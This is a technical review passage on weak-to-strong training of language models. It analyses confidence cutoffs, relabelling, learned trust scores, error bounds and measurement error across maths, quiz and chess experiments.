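With Llama 3 on GSM8K, Shi and colleagues also tried adding all the student's new answers, however inconsistent. The table compares the results, in per cent, with the full range from the filtered runs.

| First cutoff | Before relabelling | All new answers added | Only confident new answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.99 | 78.31 | 79.37 to 80.89 |
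| 60% | 80.07 | 78.84 | 80.28 to 81.50 |
| 70% | 80.28 | 80.28 | 80.36 to 81.19 |
| 80% | 80.06 | 79.59 | 80.33 to 80.74 |

Adding all the relabelled examples lowered accuracy at three cutoffs and made no difference at the fourth. The worst filtered run did better than adding them all at all four cutoffs, though by only one question at the 70% cutoff. The benefit of the second filter therefore doesn't depend on picking the best second cutoff.

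This control restores nearly all the missing questions, and with them the original mix of difficulty and topics. Accuracy didn't improve, so a shortage of hard questions can't be the only problem, and the student also needs reasonably accurate answers to them. The second filter is a compromise, since it favours the discarded questions that are easiest for the student. On MATH with a 70% first cutoff, it restored some of the smaller topics but not all.

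For DeepSeek, the team repeated the process once more, with the newest student answering the questions that remained. On each benchmark, one of three cutoffs beat the previous best score. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 73.8% on GSM8K with a 100% cutoff, and from 21.8% to 22.4% on MATH with a 30% cutoff, a gain of three questions. On SciQ, where the first filter had little effect, relabelling added only 0.2 points for the 7B student and 0.3 for the 14B student.

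### Correcting labels and reaching unlabelled questions

Shi and colleagues explain their results with a theory from *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024). The theory distinguishes two ways a student can outperform its supervisor. In pseudolabel correction, the student answers correctly where the supervisor's label was wrong. In coverage expansion, it answers correctly where the supervisor gave no label.

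A student can get mislabelled and unlabelled examples right by learning from their neighbours, which are examples so similar that a good student should treat them alike, such as two paraphrases of the same film review. Suppose a wrongly labelled review has many correctly labelled neighbours. A student that answers similar reviews in the same way can't match both the wrong label and the correct ones around it. If it matches most of the labels, it will tend to get the mislabelled review right. It will also tend to get an unlabelled review right if that review's neighbours are correctly labelled.

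The formal condition is called expansion. For the student to correct wrong labels, any sizeable group of correctly labelled examples must have enough neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones. For it to extend to unlabelled examples, those examples need enough labelled neighbours. Hunter Lang and colleagues prove upper limits on the student's error that fall as expansion increases. The limits are useful only if the student fits the weak labels well and rarely changes its answer between neighbours.

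They tested the theory on film reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", labels it negative if the reverse is true, and leaves all other reviews unlabelled. The student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained model's representation of each review. The table gives the student's highest error over five training runs.

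| True class | Supervisor's error, labelled reviews | Student's error, labelled reviews | Student's error, unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected labels on negative reviews but not on positive ones. This difference fits the theory, since measured expansion was higher for negative reviews and the calculated limit on the student's error was 5% for them, compared with 37% for positive reviews. The student also did much better than chance on reviews that contained neither word, though it had trained on none of them. This was a small test on one dataset, and the team could only approximate the expansion values.

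#### What the theory implies for a strict cutoff

A confidence cutoff removes uncertain labels. As it rises, the student has fewer label errors to correct but must work out more kinds of question without any labels, which it can do only if the discarded questions resemble some of the retained ones. A cutoff that thins out every topic evenly should therefore do little harm, but one that removes nearly all the questions of some type could do a lot. The decline in counting and probability questions is a warning sign that this may be happening.

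The theory also suggests why removing errors sometimes helps little. If a wrong label has plenty of correct neighbours, the student may overcome it without a filter. Filtering should matter more for systematic errors, because the neighbours share the mistake.

Relabelling fits this account because it provides labels in the regions that the first cutoff left without any. But Shi and colleagues did not measure expansion on their mathematics questions, so the theory can't show where recovery should peak. The limits it sets don't depend on the number of training examples. They apply to a student that has already fitted the weak labels, which a student trained for only a few updates might not have done.

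### Examples with both easy and hard patterns

A related theory identifies particular examples that a student needs. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) distinguishes easy patterns, which both models can use, from hard patterns, which only the strong model can use. Suppose a review contains the word "horrible" and some ironic praise. A supervisor that understands only the word will label the review correctly. The student can then learn from that label that this kind of irony also indicates a negative review, and recognise it in reviews without such an obvious word.

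Shin and colleagues use the term "overlap examples" for examples that contain both an easy and a hard pattern. The student learns nothing about hard patterns from examples with only an easy pattern, and examples with only a hard pattern get unreliable labels. How well the student learns hard patterns therefore depends on the number of overlap examples, not the size of the whole training set.

To find overlap examples, which have both easy and hard patterns, the researchers first set aside those on which the supervisor has low confidence, since this indicates that an example has only a hard pattern. An automatic procedure looks for a natural break in the confidence scores to set the cutoff. Among the remaining examples, the researchers count those that most resemble the low-confidence group as overlap. They can't use confidence to distinguish these from examples with only an easy pattern,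 because the supervisor relies on the easy pattern in both cases.

#### A predicted peak

Under this theory, a loose cutoff helps by removing examples with only hard patterns, whose labels are unreliable. Once those examples are gone, a stricter cutoff starts to remove overlap examples, leaving the student with fewer examples for learning the hard patterns. Recovery should peak near the cutoff that removes the last hard-only examples.

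That point differs greatly between tasks. The automatic cutoff put 8% of Amazon product reviews in the hard-only group, compared with 37% of SciQ questions and 59% of HellaSwag questions. If the theory is right, no single retained fraction will suit every dataset. But Shin and colleagues didn't use this cutoff as a filter by itself, so the predicted peak remains untested.

Their main experiment used 19 language datasets, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and a simple classifier trained on the activations of Llama 3 8B as the student. For each dataset, they kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the share of overlap examples from 0% to 100%. Accuracy generally rose with that share. On some datasets it approached the strong ceiling, while on others the student barely matched its supervisor or did worse.

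Many of the examples that overlap ones replaced had unreliable labels, so label accuracy probably rose too. Simulations with artificial data separate the two effects more clearly. When the researchers trained a student only on easy-pattern examples, adding more of them didn't improve its accuracy on hard-pattern ones. Training only on hard-pattern examples failed too, because their labels were too noisy.

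Another simulation replaced some overlap examples with easy-pattern examples. A few did little harm, but accuracy dropped significantly once they made up 30% or more of the training set, because the student relied too heavily on the easy patterns. So a strict cutoff that keeps mostly easy-pattern examples could make a student worse, even if every label is correct.

The relabelling results are also compatible with this theory. A student that has learned hard patterns from overlap examples can correctly label some of the questions its supervisor could not. If the first cutoff leaves too few overlap examples, the student won't learn those patterns, and its new labels will be poor. So relabelling should fail after a very strict first cutoff, which is another reason to test it at 90% and 100%.

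### Using what the student already knows

The strong model can also supply labels before it learns anything from the supervisor. The selective method of Hao Lang and colleagues uses the strong model's own answers as labels when a classifier rates them as likely to be right. The other questions keep their weak labels, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

The student was Qwen 14B. The table gives accuracy, with PGR in brackets, both as percentages. CosmosQA tests commonsense reasoning about short passages.

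| Supervisor | Dataset | Weak labels only | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 77.9 (46.0) | 83.3 (64.8) |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 65.9 (3.9) | 68.6 (14.9) |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 72.0 (21.4) | 75.1 (35.2) |
| Qwen 1.8B | SciQ | 88.1 (44.8) | 90.6 (70.8) |
| Qwen 1.8B | BoolQ | 80.9 (17.6) | 83.4 (40.7) |
| Qwen 1.8B | CosmosQA | 81.4 (21.2) | 83.9 (44.6) |

The selective method was better in all six cases, but the student's own answers accounted for only part of the gain. The classifier learns from ARC, a set of science questions with known answers, and the student trains on that task at the same time. In a control with Qwen 1.8B as the supervisor, the researchers kept this joint training but used weak labels for every question. Joint training alone produced 1.9 of the 2.5 points gained on SciQ, 1.7 of 2.5 on BoolQ and 0.9 of 2.5 on CosmosQA. Using the student's own answers added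 another 0.25 to 0.85 points, and adjusting the weak labels accounted for the rest.

Hao Lang and colleagues kept the classifier's threshold at 0.8 in every experiment, so their results don't show how recovery varies with the threshold. Varying it would also mean something different here, because a stricter threshold would only bring back weak labels.

The method may not transfer to the mathematics tasks on which Shi and colleagues ran their sweeps. After training on ARC, the classifier had an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ but only 0.48 on GSM8K, slightly worse than guessing. Training it on GSM8K questions with known answers raised its AUC on GSM8K to 0.69.

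## Learned trust scores on quizzes, mathematics and chess

In the sweeps by Shi and colleagues, a stricter cutoff gave the student cleaner labels but fewer of them. Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the number of labels fixed and varied how they chose them. Students trained on the labels with the highest "trust scores" usually did almost as well as students trained on the same number of correct labels. The most striking result, on multiple-choice quizzes, may be partly due to an overlap between datasets. In a set of chess runs, they also varied the number of labels, which works as a coarse sweep of the cutoff.

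### How a trust function scores labels

The trust function is the small network introduced earlier. It uses the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token of its answer to estimate the chance that this weak label is correct. The student trains on the n answers with the highest scores.

The team also tested other inputs to the network on chess puzzles, with Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor. The network ranked the labels best with its standard input, reaching an AUC of 0.96. The AUC was 0.77 with activations from the first layer and 0.74 with activations at the last token of the question, before the supervisor has written a move. Since 0.74 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, the network can predict some mistakes from the question alone, presumably because the trust score partly reflects how hard the puzzle is.

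The network learned a useful ranking from fairly little data. Its AUC was 0.84 after training on 1,000 labelled puzzles and 0.96 after 50,000. But a network trained on chess was almost useless on quizzes, with an AUC of 0.56.

### How many labels each student received

On each quiz dataset, the team counted how many of the supervisor's answers were correct and kept that many labels, up to 2,000. On mathematics, it also counted the correct answers but kept slightly fewer labels, to allow for mistakes by the trust function. On chess, it always kept 50,000 labels.

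The selection didn't use the correct answers, but the quiz budget is favourable. Below the 2,000 limit, it equals the number of correct labels, so a perfect ranking would keep all of them and no wrong ones. Someone without the correct answers would have to estimate that number and could easily choose a worse budget.

The ceiling model also trained on only n labels, all of them correct. A PGR of 100% therefore means that n weak labels were as useful as n correct ones. A model trained on correct answers to every question in the pool might have scored higher.

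### Quizzes

The team trained the trust function on MMLU and applied it to five other multiple-choice datasets: OpenBookQA, SciQ, SocialIQA, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC. The supervisors were Qwen3-0.6B and OLMo2-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The choice of labels mattered most when OLMo2-1B supervised OLMo2-13B. The table gives averages over the five datasets, in per cent. "Output confidence" is the average log-probability per token that the supervisor assigns to its answer.

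| Training labels for OLMo2-13B | Accuracy | Recovery | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 73.8 | 0 | 80.6 |
| Random weak labels | 74.7 | 12.2 | 82.9 |
| Highest output confidence | 75.1 | 17.6 | 84.0 |
| Two supervisors agree | 76.7 | 39.2 | 88.2 |
| Highest output confidence, with five solved examples in the prompt | 77.9 | 55.4 | 91.3 |
| Highest score from an existing reward model | 78.4 | 62.2 | 92.7 |
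| Highest trust score | 80.9 | 95.9 | 99.2 |
| Correct labels | 81.2 | 100 | 100 |

#### Converting Recovery to PGR

Recovery measures progress from the untrained student's 73.8%, while PGR measures it from the supervisor's 43.1%. To convert one to the other, let u be the PGR of the untrained student, which is (73.8 − 43.1)/(81.2 − 43.1) = 0.806. Then

PGR = u + (1 − u) × Recovery

For the trust score, this gives 0.806 + 0.194 × 0.959 = 0.992.

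Accuracy was 6.2 points higher with trusted labels than with random labels. This difference raises recovery from 12% to 96% because even correct labels improved the untrained student by only 7.4 points. It raises PGR only from 83% to 99% because PGR also counts the untrained student's large lead over its supervisor.

#### A possible overlap between datasets

Most of the 6.2 points came from OpenBookQA. Random weak labels lowered the student's accuracy there from 65.4% to 54.2%, while trusted labels raised it to 78.8%. Without this dataset, recovery would be 70% for random labels, 73% for output confidence and 99% for the trust score.

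The trust function also scored some datasets suspiciously well. Its AUC was at least 0.996 on OpenBookQA and both ARC sets, but between 0.69 and 0.85 on SciQ and SocialIQA. Training it on MMLU gave a higher average AUC (0.92) than training it on questions from the dataset it would score (0.82). Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the size of MMLU's training set, about 100,000 questions.

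However, the large auxiliary training set distributed with MMLU consists of questions from other benchmarks, including ARC and OpenBookQA. If the team used it, as the figure of 100,000 suggests, the network may have learned the right answers to some of the questions it later scored. Its near-perfect ranking would then be weak evidence of how well it works on new questions.

SciQ and SocialIQA give a fairer test. The study has eight students, so these two datasets provide 16 comparisons. Trusted labels beat random ones in all 16, by an average of 1.3 points, and beat labels chosen by output confidence in 15, by an average of 1.0. Output confidence worked better when the prompt included five solved examples. Trusted labels still beat this version in 11 comparisons, but by an average of only 0.2 points across all 16.

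### Mathematics

For mathematics, the students were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the solutions they wrote if the answer matched the label. The training problems came from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and the test problems from AIME, an American competition for high-school students. The trust function was trained on the easier MATH benchmark. The table gives accuracy, with PGR in brackets, both in per cent.

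| Supervisor | Student | Random labels | Highest output confidence | Highest trust score | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 19.6 (82) | 20.7 (88) | 22.0 (95) | 22.9 (100) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 26.0 (94) | 25.6 (92) | 26.6 (97) | 27.4 (100) |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | 27.2 (92) | 26.7 (89) | 27.9 (96) | 28.7 (100) |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 26.8 (83) | 27.3 (88) | 27.4 (89) | 28.4 (100) |

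Trusted labels were best in every row, but they beat random labels by only 0.6 points in two rows and 0.7 in another. The team used the correct answers to find the difficulty levels where the supervisor was more accurate, then drew more of the random labels from those levels. This made the random labels an unusually strong baseline and means the comparison partly controls for difficulty.

The trust score also favoured easy problems. With Qwen3-1.7B as the supervisor, 57% of the 416 trusted problems came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, which contained 12% of the pool. About 80% of the trusted labels at this level were correct, compared with about 20% at the two hardest levels.

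Overall, about 69% of the trusted labels from Qwen3-1.7B were correct, yet its students reached PGRs of 95% and 97%. Earlier research found that reinforcement learning can improve Qwen models at mathematics even when the rewards are spurious, so these results don't necessarily mean that wrong labels do little harm.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues checked this by using Gemma 3 1B to supervise Llama 3.1 8B, a model less prone to the problem. They kept 500 labels from a pool of about 7,500 MATH problems and tested Llama on other MATH problems.

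| Training labels for Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| None (weak supervisor) | 43.5% | 0% |
| None (untrained student) | 45.8% | 27% |
| Random weak labels | 43.0% | −7% |
| Highest output confidence | 41.3% | −27% |
| Highest confidence as stated by the supervisor | 44.2% | 9% |
| Highest trust score | 51.1% | 92% |
| Correct labels | 51.7% | 100% |

The ranking made a large difference here. Only the trust score produced a student better than the untrained one, and choosing the most confident outputs was worse than choosing at random. The trust function was trained on GSM8K, and 95% of the labels it selected were correct. The trust score's Recovery, calculated as in the other rows, is 89.3%. The 92.2% that the paper reports as Recovery is the PGR.

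### Chess

The chess puzzles came from Lichess. The pretrained models rarely produced a valid move, so the team first fine-tuned each supervisor on 10,000 puzzles with correct answers. The students did not get this fine-tuning and scored 0% before training.

Recovery is higher than PGR when the untrained student scores below its supervisor and both measures are under 100%. For example, the supervisor OLMo2-1B scored 28.5%. Its student, OLMo2-13B, scored 38.3% with random labels, 41.5% with trusted labels and 54.5% with correct labels. Recovery with trusted labels was therefore 76.1%, while PGR was 50.0%.

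Wrong labels probably don't explain the remaining 13 points, because about 93% of the trusted labels were correct. The ceiling model trained on different puzzles, though the same number of them. The puzzles with trusted labels may have been too easy or too similar for OLMo2-13B to learn as much from them. The team didn't test this explanation with OLMo2, but ran two relevant controls with Qwen3.

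#### Matching the difficulty of the puzzles

Puzzles with the highest trust scores had lower ratings than average, so any gains for the student might come from easier puzzles rather than cleaner labels. To test this, the team drew a random set of puzzles with the same mix of ratings as the trusted set and kept the supervisor's labels, right or wrong.

In the second control, the team kept the trusted puzzles and replaced the supervisor's moves with Lichess's answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four students supervised by Qwen3-0.6B.

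| Puzzles | Labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Weak | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Random, matched for difficulty | Weak | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Highest trust score | Weak | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Highest trust score | Correct | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Random | Correct | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

Matching the puzzles' difficulty improved the 1.7B and 4B students by 2.7 points each. That is most of the trust score's 3.3-point gain for the 1.7B student, but about a third of its 8.4-point gain for the 4B student. The 8B and 14B students did worse with difficulty-matched puzzles than with random ones, so easier puzzles can't explain why trusted labels helped them.

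Difficulty may not fully explain the smaller students' gains either. The supervisor was probably right more often on easy puzzles, which would make the labels in the matched set more accurate than those in the random set. The team says the two sets had comparable label accuracy but doesn't give figures.

#### Giving the trusted puzzles correct labels

The last two rows of the table show the effect of choosing different puzzles when every label is correct. The trusted puzzles were better for the 1.7B and 14B students, by 1.8 and 3.7 points, and worse for the 4B and 8B students, by 1.0 and 0.8. For Qwen3, choosing easier puzzles did not consistently lower performance when the number of puzzles stayed the same. This makes the large shortfall with OLMo2-13B harder to explain by difficulty alone.

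Replacing the trusted labels with correct ones changed only 4.7% of them and slightly lowered accuracy for all four students, probably because some of the "wrong" labels were good moves. The team used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to compare the "wrong" labels with the official answers, and it often rated the supervisor's move higher. About two-thirds of the moves led to checkmate. A PGR above 100% is easier to reach when the "correct" labels aren't always the best ones.

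### The number of puzzles as a coarse sweep

The team repeated the chess experiment for the 1.7B and 4B students with between 500 and 50,000 puzzles. Keeping fewer puzzles from the top of the same ranking amounts to setting a stricter cutoff. For each number of puzzles, the team also trained a student on the same number of correct labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Puzzles kept | 1.7B, trusted labels | 1.7B, correct labels | 4B, trusted labels | 4B, correct labels |
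|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 30.2 | 28.4 |
| 25,000 | 27.4 | 23.8 | 33.5 | 38.7 |
| 50,000 | 25.4 | 23.0 | 35.4 | 36.3 |

#### The fall at small sizes

Both students learn almost nothing from 1,000 puzzles, even when the labels are correct. The main cause is therefore too little training, not label errors or the trust score's choice of puzzles.

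This could be because there were too few puzzles or too few updates. One pass over 50,000 puzzles in batches of 128 takes about 390 updates, while one pass over 5,000 takes about 39. The students also had to learn how to write a valid move, which may have used up much of a short training run. More passes over the same puzzles would have shown whether too few updates were the problem, but the team didn't report such runs.

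The result supports a similar explanation for the collapse at the 100% cutoff in Shi and colleagues' MATH sweep, where the student may have had only a few updates. But their student learned from worked solutions, which contain far more text than a single chess move, so it could have needed a very different number of examples.

#### The dip at the largest size

With trusted labels, the 1.7B student peaks at 25,000 puzzles and loses 2.0 points at 50,000. The 4B student gains 1.9 points over the same range. Taken alone, the 1.7B curve looks like the predicted peak, after which less reliable labels outweigh the benefit of more data.

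But accuracy also falls between 25,000 and 50,000 puzzles when the labels are correct, by 0.8 points for the 1.7B student and 2.4 points for the 4B student. So something other than label errors can cause a dip of this size, either chance or some feature of the training recipe.

The trusted labels also contained few errors that could cause a dip, since about 95% of the 50,000 were correct. Even if the first 25,000 had no errors, more than 90% of the next 25,000 must have been correct, and under the effective-label formula those would be well worth adding. The sweep covers only the strict end of the range, where most labels are right. It would have to continue well beyond 50,000 to show the effect of poor labels.

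#### One ceiling or several

The table also shows how the choice of ceiling can change the shape of a PGR curve. The ceiling can be the model trained on 50,000 correct labels for every size, or the model trained on the same number of correct labels as the student. The results for the 4B student are below.

| Puzzles kept | PGR, one ceiling | PGR, matching ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 79% | 108% |
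| 25,000 | 90% | 84% |
| 50,000 | 97% | 97% |

With one ceiling, recovery rises steadily along with the student's accuracy. With matching ceilings, recovery is highest at 10,000 puzzles, even though the student is 5.2 points less accurate than at 50,000. Recovery with matching ceilings measures how good the weak labels are compared with correct ones, but finding the cutoff that produces the best student requires a single ceiling.

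### A cutoff that limits label errors

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing a cutoff when the right number of labels is unknown. For each possible cutoff, the rule uses a small calibration set of target-task questions with known answers to calculate an upper bound on the share of retained labels that are wrong. It then picks the loosest cutoff whose bound is at most 10%.

#### Deriving the bound

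Suppose n calibration labels pass a cutoff and a share r̂ of them are wrong. The true error rate r among all labels that would pass could be higher than r̂ if the calibration set contained unusually few errors by chance. Hoeffding's inequality (1963) limits the probability that r̂ underestimates r by t or more.

The derivation starts from Markov's inequality: the chance that a positive quantity reaches a given value is at most its average divided by that value. Applying this to e^(λn(r − r̂)), for any positive λ, gives

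P(r − r̂ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−λnt) × average of e^(λn(r − r̂))

The exponent n(r − r̂) is a sum of n independent terms, one per label. Each term is r − 1 if the label is wrong and r if it is right, so its average is zero and its two values are 1 apart. Hoeffding proved that each such term multiplies the average by at most e^(λ²/8). Therefore

P(r − r̂ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−λnt + nλ²/8)

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = 4t, where it equals e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ, the accepted chance of being wrong, and solving for t gives the margin

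t = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For any cutoff fixed in advance, the true error rate is at most r̂ + t with probability at least 1 − δ.

#### The bound on chess

The team used 3,000 calibration puzzles and set δ to 0.1. The rule chose a trust score of 0.895 as the cutoff, which about 474 of the puzzles passed. The margin is

√(2.303 / 948) ≈ 0.049

The bound could stay below 10% only if the observed error rate was under about 5%, which allowed at most 24 wrong labels among the 474. On a separate pool of puzzles, the cutoff kept 16.1% of the labels, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong.

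Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound because it has to hold for any error rate. With 24 errors in 474 labels, an exact binomial calculation would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 6.6% instead of 10%. The rule therefore tends to choose a stricter cutoff than its 10% limit requires.

The calibration set needs correct answers from the target task, although the trust function does not. Calibration may still be a good use of those answers. In the chess sweep, students trained directly on 5,000 correct labels reached accuracies of only 1.7% and 4.0%, so training on 3,000 with the same recipe would probably have helped little.

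#### Trying many cutoffs

The 90% guarantee holds for a single cutoff chosen in advance, but the rule tests one cutoff for each of the 3,000 scores in the calibration set. Some cutoffs may pass only because the labels above them happened to contain few errors, and choosing the loosest one that passes makes such luck more likely to affect the result.

The standard Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of cutoffs. If each of 3,000 bounds has at most a 0.1/3,000 chance of failing, the chance that any of them fails is at most 0.1. The guarantee then covers whichever cutoff the rule picks. But ln(1/δ) rises from 2.3 to 10.3, and the margin for 474 labels becomes

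√(10.31 / 948) ≈ 0.104

That is over the 10% limit even if every label is correct. To meet the limit, at least 516 labels would have to pass with no errors. Looser cutoffs have smaller margins but let in more errors. The lowest bound the team got at any cutoff was about 15.1%, so no cutoff qualifies with the correction.

The team reported its result without the correction, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover the cutoff it chose, although the error rate on the separate pool stayed below 10%. The team suggests two ways to restore the guarantee. Trying only 100 cutoffs would reduce the margin for 474 labels to 0.085, but the guarantee would then hold only if no more than six of those labels were wrong. The team could instead choose a cutoff on one half of the calibration set and check it on the other half, where about 237 labels would pass and the margin would be 0.070. Both options would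 require cleaner labels than the original rule, and so probably a stricter cutoff.

#### Why the rule doesn't find the peak

The rule is based only on label accuracy, but recovery also depends on how many examples remain and what the student can learn from them. In the chess sweep, students trained entirely on correct labels scored from 0% to 38.7%, depending on the number of puzzles. All of those training sets would meet the 10% limit.

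The limit can also be too strict. For the perfectly calibrated supervisor in the earlier example, the best cutoff leaves 17% of the retained labels wrong. Allowing only 10% errors would raise the cutoff to 80% confidence. The 10,000 weak labels would then be as useful as 2,560 correct ones, down from about 2,960 at the best cutoff and barely more than with no filter.

The mathematics results suggest the same problem with a 10% limit on wrong labels. About 31% of the trusted labels from Qwen3-1.7B were wrong, so the limit would have rejected them, yet the students trained on them nearly matched the ceiling. This evidence is weaker because Qwen responds unusually to poor rewards.

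Choosing a different limit would move the cutoff, but the rule doesn't determine which limit gives the best student. Uzunoğlu and colleagues didn't report training a student at the 0.895 cutoff or comparing it with students at other cutoffs. Finding the best cutoff would require training students at several cutoffs and scoring each one against correct answers.

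## How much of the curves is measurement error

Even when students are scored against correct answers, a test of 500 or 1,319 questions measures their accuracy only to within a point or two. PGR magnifies that error because it divides by the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. In three of the four mathematics sweeps by Shi and colleagues, the typical error is about 20 points of PGR. The steep falls on MATH are much too large to be chance, but the error is too large to tell which cutoff between 60% and 90% is best for Llama 3 on GSM8K.

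### From accuracy to PGR

A score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. For answers marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. About two-thirds of the time, a score falls within one standard error of what the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

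With Llama 3 on GSM8K, the students score about 80% on 1,319 questions, so each score has a standard error of 1.1 points. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is only 5.56 points, so one standard error in a student's score shifts PGR by about 20 points.

| Sweep | Representative score | Test questions | Standard error, accuracy | Gap | Standard error, PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 80% | 1,319 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 20 |
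| Llama 3, MATH | 30% | 500 | 2.0 | 9.4 | 22 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 70% | 1,319 | 1.3 | 27.3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 18% | 500 | 1.7 | 8.2 | 21 |

The two GSM8K sweeps use the same test, but PGR is about four times as precise for DeepSeek because DeepSeek's performance gap is five times as wide.

These figures leave out the errors in the supervisor's and ceiling model's scores. When all the errors are small compared with the gap, the error in PGR is approximately

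(student error − (1 − PGR) × supervisor error − PGR × ceiling error) / gap

Error in the ceiling matters most when recovery is nearly complete. With Llama 3 on GSM8K, the student at the 70% cutoff has a PGR of 98.6%. Its PGR would be 123% if the ceiling were one standard error lower and 82% if it were one standard error higher. Error in the ceiling doesn't affect which cutoff looks best.

### Comparing two students

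If two students took separate tests, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 1.4 times that of one score. All the students in a sweep answer the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. Miller's formula for this case is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two students' results on individual questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found a rule of thumb for many benchmarks: the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one model's score. In Miller's formula, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Students that start from the same pretrained model and share much of their training data may agree more than that. With a correlation of 0.8, the error would be about a third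 smaller.

These errors describe how well a test compares two particular students. Another student trained at the same cutoff might score differently, and Shi and colleagues report only one run per cutoff. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a different random subset of the data changed about 11% of predictions in weak-to-strong training on yes-or-no tasks. If each change is as likely to help as to hurt, two students trained at the same cutoff would typically differ by about 0.9 points on 1,319 questions, or 1.5 points on 500. This difference is about 16 points of PGR in either Llama sweep.

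A training run can also turn out worse on most questions at once, and a longer test can't average this out. Wang compared models that differed only in their random training seed. On one question-answering benchmark, the models had significantly different scores more often than chance would predict. This happened less often on HellaSwag.

### Which features survive

By Wang's rule of thumb, if every cutoff in a sweep were equally good, the best and worst of eight students would still differ by about two standard errors by chance, and by more than three only about one time in 20. The table compares these gaps with those in the actual sweeps, in percentage points of accuracy.

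| Sweep | Best minus worst filtered student | Expected from chance alone | Exceeded by chance one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 11.8 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 3.6 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

Both MATH curves show a real effect of the cutoff, unless results vary a great deal between training runs. With Llama 3, the fall of 10 points between the 90% and 100% cutoffs is about five standard errors. The students at the other seven cutoffs also differ from one another by more than chance would usually produce, so the rise towards the middle is probably real too. The position of the peak is less certain, because the student at the 70% cutoff beat the one at 80% by only six questions and the one at 90% by nine.

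On GSM8K, the Llama students' scores differ no more than expected if the cutoff had no effect, and those with cutoffs from 60% to 90% are within a fifth of a standard error of each other. The fall at 100% may be real, since that student gets 28 fewer questions right than the one at 70% (1.9 standard errors), and scores in the other sweeps are also lowest at or near the strictest cutoff. But this fall is much weaker evidence than either fall on MATH.

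DeepSeek's fall on GSM8K is also uncertain. The results at the 70% and 100% cutoffs differ by 47 questions, or 2.8 standard errors, but these are the best and worst of eight cutoffs, and chance produces a spread that large nearly one time in ten. The same difference would be convincing if the two cutoffs had been chosen in advance.

The gains over the unfiltered baseline on GSM8K are less likely to be measurement error. At the 30% cutoff, the loosest one, they are about four standard errors for Llama 3 and five for DeepSeek. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for them, though voting and format checks may have contributed.

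### The larger MATH test

Shi and colleagues checked some of their DeepSeek students on a larger MATH test. The table gives accuracy, with PGR in brackets, both in per cent.

| Model | 500 questions | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 11.4 (0) | 9.3 (0) |
| Strong ceiling | 19.6 (100) | 20.1 (100) |
| 30% cutoff | 21.2 (119.5) | 20.0 (98.5) |
| 40% cutoff | 19.6 (100.0) | 17.6 (76.4) |
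| 50% cutoff | 17.6 (75.6) | 16.8 (69.6) |

The order of the three cutoffs held, but their PGR fell by 21, 24 and 6 points. With 5,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.5 points of accuracy, or 5 points of PGR. The 30% cutoff now leads the 40% cutoff by more than four standard errors. The 40% cutoff leads the 50% cutoff by only 1.4 standard errors, so their order could still be due to chance.

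PGR fell because the students scored lower and the ceiling model scored higher. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the supervisor's lower score, but a lower supervisor score raises PGR for any student below the ceiling. If the supervisor had stayed at 11.4%, the three values would have been even lower, at 98%, 71% and 62%.

The larger test may also overlap with the training questions. Yang and colleagues excluded only the 500 test questions from their two training pools, so the pools include the other 4,500 questions from the official 5,000-question test set. If Yang and colleagues split the problems at random, about 2,250 of those went into the pool that Shi and colleagues used. Shi and colleagues call the larger test "untrained", so they may have removed the overlap. But every score they report on it is a multiple of 0.02%, as one would expect if they tested on all 5,000 questions.

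Any overlap would help the ceiling model most, because it trained on correct solutions, and this would lower the students' PGR. Of the five models in the table, only the ceiling model's score rose, although the change is small enough to be chance.

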